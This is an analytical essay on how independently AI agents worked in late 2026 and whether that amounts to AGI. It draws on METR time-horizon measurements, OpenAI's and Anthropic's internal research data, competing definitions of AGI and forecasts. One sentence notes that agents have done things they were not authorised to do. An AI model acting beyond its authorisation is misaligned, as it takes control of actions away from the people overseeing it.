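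A fair test would give two copies of a model the same experience, one as text to read and the other as training data. Akyürek and colleagues came close to this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, the model scored 50.5 per cent with ten worked examples in its prompt, and 57.8 per cent when the team also trained it briefly on those examples. The model therefore learned something from training that it had not learned from reading. However, it was small, and the best models of 2026 may make better use of what they read. Apple's results show how well notes can work, but not whether training on the same practice would have worked better.

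Notes also become harder to use as experience accumulates. An agent that wrote 500 words for every hour of work would have a million words after a 2,000-hour year. It could read only a selection at the start of each task, and it would find the right lesson only if it recognised that the lesson applied. Some skills, such as how firmly to hold a ripe tomato, are hard to put into words. Changing the agent's weights might avoid both problems, but it can erase older abilities, as it did in several of the reinforcement learning experiments. It is also harder for a person to inspect or delete a change to the weights than a line in a file.

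### What each definition of AGI requires

Of the kinds of interaction, practice in software is the most plausible requirement for independent competence, at least in work done on a computer. The evidence shows that such practice is very useful, but not that it is the only method that could work. The evidence is also strongest for tasks where a program can check success, and much of the judgement that Schulman found lacking cannot be checked that way.

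Contact with the physical world matters only if the definition of AGI includes physical work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, management professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks "you can do with a computer", a standard that a system without a body could meet. OpenAI's Charter refers to most economically valuable work, much of which is physical, and ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can acquire. By either of these two definitions, AGI would need to control machines well, but Apple's results suggest it might learn much of what it needs without training in a body.

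ARC Prize's definition also requires a system to acquire skills as efficiently as people do, so the system must learn from new experience. This requires some form of lasting memory, but the definition does not specify whether the memory has to be in the weights. For a project that lasts hours or days, retained reasoning and good notes may be enough. The case for changing the weights is stronger for a job that lasts years, where a person gains skills that are hard to write down, but nobody has yet tested the two approaches for that long.

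## How independently systems work in late 2026, and whether that is AGI

Nobody has yet left an AI agent alone in a job for years, but researchers have measured how long a task an agent can finish without help. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method, which estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The model may work faster than the person, so one with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

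### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all of them involved software or research. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the method:

1. People with relevant expertise attempt the tasks, which gives METR a human completion time for each one.
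2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where this curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's horizon.

If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

The number *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent success and 63 minutes at 80 per cent. Together these imply a *b* of about 0.53, which gives the following chances:

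| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 95 per cent |
| 63 minutes | 80 per cent |
| 8 hours | 58 per cent |
| 40 hours | 37 per cent |

The model would finish more than a third of week-long tasks but fail one in five tasks that take about an hour. Someone who could easily check the results might give it the week-long tasks and discard the failures. Someone who needed a 95 per cent success rate without checking could trust it only with tasks of up to about three minutes. The curve is least certain at its two ends, but a 50 per cent horizon is clearly a poor guide to how much a model can do unsupervised.

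### From nine seconds to 16 hours

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

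*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives most of these figures in rounded form. The GPT-3 figure comes from the first version of METR's test, and the Opus 4.6 figure reflects a correction that lowered the February estimate. The horizon doubled about eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. GPT-3's nine-second horizon supports the critics who said in 2020 that it could not pursue goals unaided.

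The latest values are very uncertain. METR can find the limit of a model's ability only by using tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee reports that METR's range for that model was 5 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound.

METR's human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and also counting the failed ones raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so the trend is more reliable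 than any single value in the table. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the trend.

A tenfold increase in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range between GPT-4 and o1, so METR's chart overstates their progress in 2023 and 2024. This correction does not apply to the growth from o1 to Opus 4.6.

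### What the trend says about the three positions

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is central to working independently.

The series alone cannot show whether these gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better harnesses. Epoch AI notes that METR tested most models in the same harness, with small changes for o1, so improvements to its harness probably explain little of the early growth. But successive models usually differed in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

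METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. When it revised its tasks in January 2026, the recent trend was about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* links this faster pace to the growing amount of computation that laboratories use for reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1 per cent of its computation this way can increase that amount tenfold without needing much more computation in total, but one that already uses half cannot. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. This explanation fits the combination position, but other parts of training changed during the same years, and no experiment has separated their effects on METR's tasks.

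### Work that a program cannot mark

Most of METR's original tasks had a clear goal and a result that software could check. Reinforcement learning also works best under these conditions. A long time horizon on these tasks might therefore not carry over to work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested how independently AI systems work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI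 systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The models' failure to design useful tests shows that they could not replace METR's researchers at this task. That is a higher standard than matching an average skilled adult, because METR's staff are specialists and many capable programmers might also fail to impress them. The failure is still striking, since designing tests is METR's own kind of work and the staff who judged the designs would have liked to use good ones.

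Epoch AI tried the newest models on its own work in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. Both had also done well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, so being able to explore a new environment and work out its rules is evidently not enough for professional work.

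The same distinction appears in research, where an agent can work through a long project without help and still produce something that an expert would not accept. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and newer models have appeared since.

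### How often OpenAI's agents need help

Data from inside the laboratories covers far more work than these tests do. OpenAI reported on how AI was changing its own research in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), and said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to The Rundown AI, this means a system that handles well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that last several days. People still choose the research priorities.

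According to Gear Live (2026), a person also intervened at least once in more than half of the system's successful tasks that took four to eight hours. A count of successful tasks can therefore greatly overstate how many an agent would complete alone. The figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did, since an intervention might be a one-line hint or a complete change of approach.

OpenAI also reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure adds up the running time of all the agents, many of which work at once. Four agents that each spend six hours on a failed approach would count as three workdays.

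In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* gave estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

A rough fit of METR's curve to these figures, using the middle of each range, puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every five months, a rate between METR's original estimate and its later ones. The same fit puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These 80 per cent figures extend the curve well beyond the data, but they suggest that agents improved more at completing some difficult tasks than at completing easy ones reliably.

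OpenAI cautions that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

Success rates also varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. On the combination position, AI development needs those environments most, and people still have to do much of the work of making them.

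According to the same article, OpenAI researchers who worked on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas for the models jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had contributed important ones. Staff still thought they were better at judging which research directions were promising, although one doubted this would last long.

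### Why the benchmark and the workplace disagree

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks figures like OpenAI's discredit the forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI agents reach 80 per cent success on real internal tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faults in the agents' tools. METR's chart put Mythos Preview at four hours at the same success rate, and projections for later models are much longer. Naam finds that these projections are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

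Part of the difference comes from who set the human times. METR's testers are skilled programmers, but they usually don't know the code they are given. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might then take one of METR's testers up to 20 hours, which would bring OpenAI's 50 per cent horizon close to METR's measurement for Mythos Preview.

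A factor of ten does not cover the whole gap at 80 per cent, but Naam's comparison relies on a projection that may be too high even for METR's kind of task. Among models that METR has tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the ECI. The projection assumes that newer models follow the same rule, which nobody has confirmed with tasks long enough to test it. The rest of the gap probably arises because real work depends on other people's decisions and on unwritten information.

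Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of dependable office work. It is weaker evidence that agents have stopped improving, since OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks roughly doubled or more in seven months.

In the past year, agents have also done things they were not authorised to do, so an agent that can finish a task without help may still need supervision.

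### Faster research without independent researchers

On 5 November 2026, METR published a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that led many people to expect AGI sooner. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and conducted about 15 interviews there. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They thought most of the acceleration by October 2026 probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

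Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason. It saw no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would halt progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

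Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said explaining what drove the speedup could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

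Even if METR's estimate is right, it is limited evidence of how well AI systems work independently. Anthropic told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, though METR saw signs that this might soon change. A researcher whose agents write code and monitor experiments can do far more in a week without letting any of them run a project.

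This helps explain why Mowshowitz and Naam judge the same forecast so differently. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, imagined AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. Mowshowitz says METR's estimated speedup is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that AI can do unaided by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right if AI assistance has proved more valuable than the scenario assumed and full independence harder to achieve.

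### Two answers to whether this is AGI

In February 2026 Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Their commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, cites the models' success on the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation, and the breadth of what they can do. The commentary does not require a system to be perfect or know everything, since no person meets that standard.

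They also answer the objection that language models lack agency. They accept that these models don't form goals of their own and usually act only when asked. But they think that intelligence and autonomy are separate, even though people normally have both. An oracle that answered every question correctly but acted only when asked would still be intelligent.

This answer addresses the lack of self-chosen goals better than a lack of independent competence. An employee whose manager sets every goal may still have to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them for weeks at a time. A system that couldn't do this would lack a cognitive ability as well as initiative.

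In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that Chen and colleagues had weakened the definition of AGI. In their view, AGI has always required a system to act on goals, adapt to new situations and perform reliably in many environments. They consider the Turing test poor evidence because a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges. Companies can also train models on material that closely resembles a benchmark, which raises scores without a matching improvement elsewhere.

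Their more general objection is that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from those without, and could do so with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they had the human concept of a person. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers.

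The news study is relevant to independent competence even if one doesn't care how a model works inside. An agent that can't tell when it lacks evidence will press on when it should ask for help. The pigeon comparison is less persuasive against a system that succeeds at a very wide range of new tasks, because at some point the simplest explanation for those successes is an ability that generalises.

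Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models struggle with long reasoning and depend on people to set tasks, evaluate results and correct errors. OpenAI's November figures support the last part of this claim. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues were writing before GPT-6 Astra matched or beat the human baseline on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, so their description of models as brittle in new situations needs at least some qualification.

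### A score in place of a verdict

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how close a system is to AGI, which it defines as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual and auditory processing, speed, and several kinds of memory.

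GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information from experience. The totals weight each ability equally, and different weights would change them. The scores for each ability are more informative because they show where a model would fail as an employee. An employee who could do advanced mathematics but remembered nothing from one day to the next would need a great deal of help.

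Autonomy is not one of the ten areas. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Hendrycks's team in support of their own standard, but the two standards differ somewhat. A model with excellent memory and reasoning could in principle score 100 per cent without ever having run a project. It would probably be good at running one, but the scorecard wouldn't test this directly.

### Which disagreements new evidence could settle

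Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's November figures as exactly right, they could still disagree about whether the models are AGI. More measurements would not settle this, because the definitions differ on whether intelligence requires autonomy. Chen and colleagues think it does not, so they could still call the models AGI, and the Levels of AGI grid does not require autonomy either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think autonomy is necessary, as it is under OpenAI's Charter, so they could still decline to call the models AGI.

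People also disagree about facts, such as whether high benchmark scores predict success in unfamiliar work, whether models can recognise their own errors, and whether written notes can make up for the memory that models lack. The answers affect whether models count as AGI under almost every definition. If Epoch AI's tests had found that Fable 5.2 worked as well as an employee, for example, the claim that models lack real-world reliability would have been much harder to defend.

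Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, whose definition of AGI covers most intellectual work done on a computer, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Mollick had asked it to start a profitable business and carry out original academic research, among other things, and found the research interesting and useful. His judgement rests on one expert's experience with one model, but the word "jagged" fits OpenAI's data, where success ranged from 25 to 79 per cent within a single company's research.

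### What forecasters expect, and of what

Forecasts of AGI in late 2026 are more than 20 years apart, but they do not all describe the same event.

| Forecast or target | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, original scenario from 2025 | AI that completes software tasks taking a person over a year | End of 2027 |
| Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly end of 2027 |
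| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median of 2050 |

Mowshowitz quotes the extrapolation by Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 after surveying its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance that, by then, most of the panel would agree it had arrived. Metaculus's median for its stronger question is October 2032, which falls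 between the two groups' dates.

A system could automate most AI research in 2028 and still not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition for years. It would also have to outperform very good lawyers, accountants and teachers, and lagging in just one occupation would delay the date. Differences in definition therefore explain a good part of the gap between 2028 and 2050. The rest reflects disagreement about how quickly skills learned on tasks a program can check will spread to tasks it can't. The institute has said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

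The early forecasts depend heavily on which trend continues. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, the 50 per cent horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 2,000 hours, a full working year, in the second half of 2028. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in spring 2030. If the horizon instead started at two hours, the rough estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks, and doubled every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. In all three cases, the system would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.
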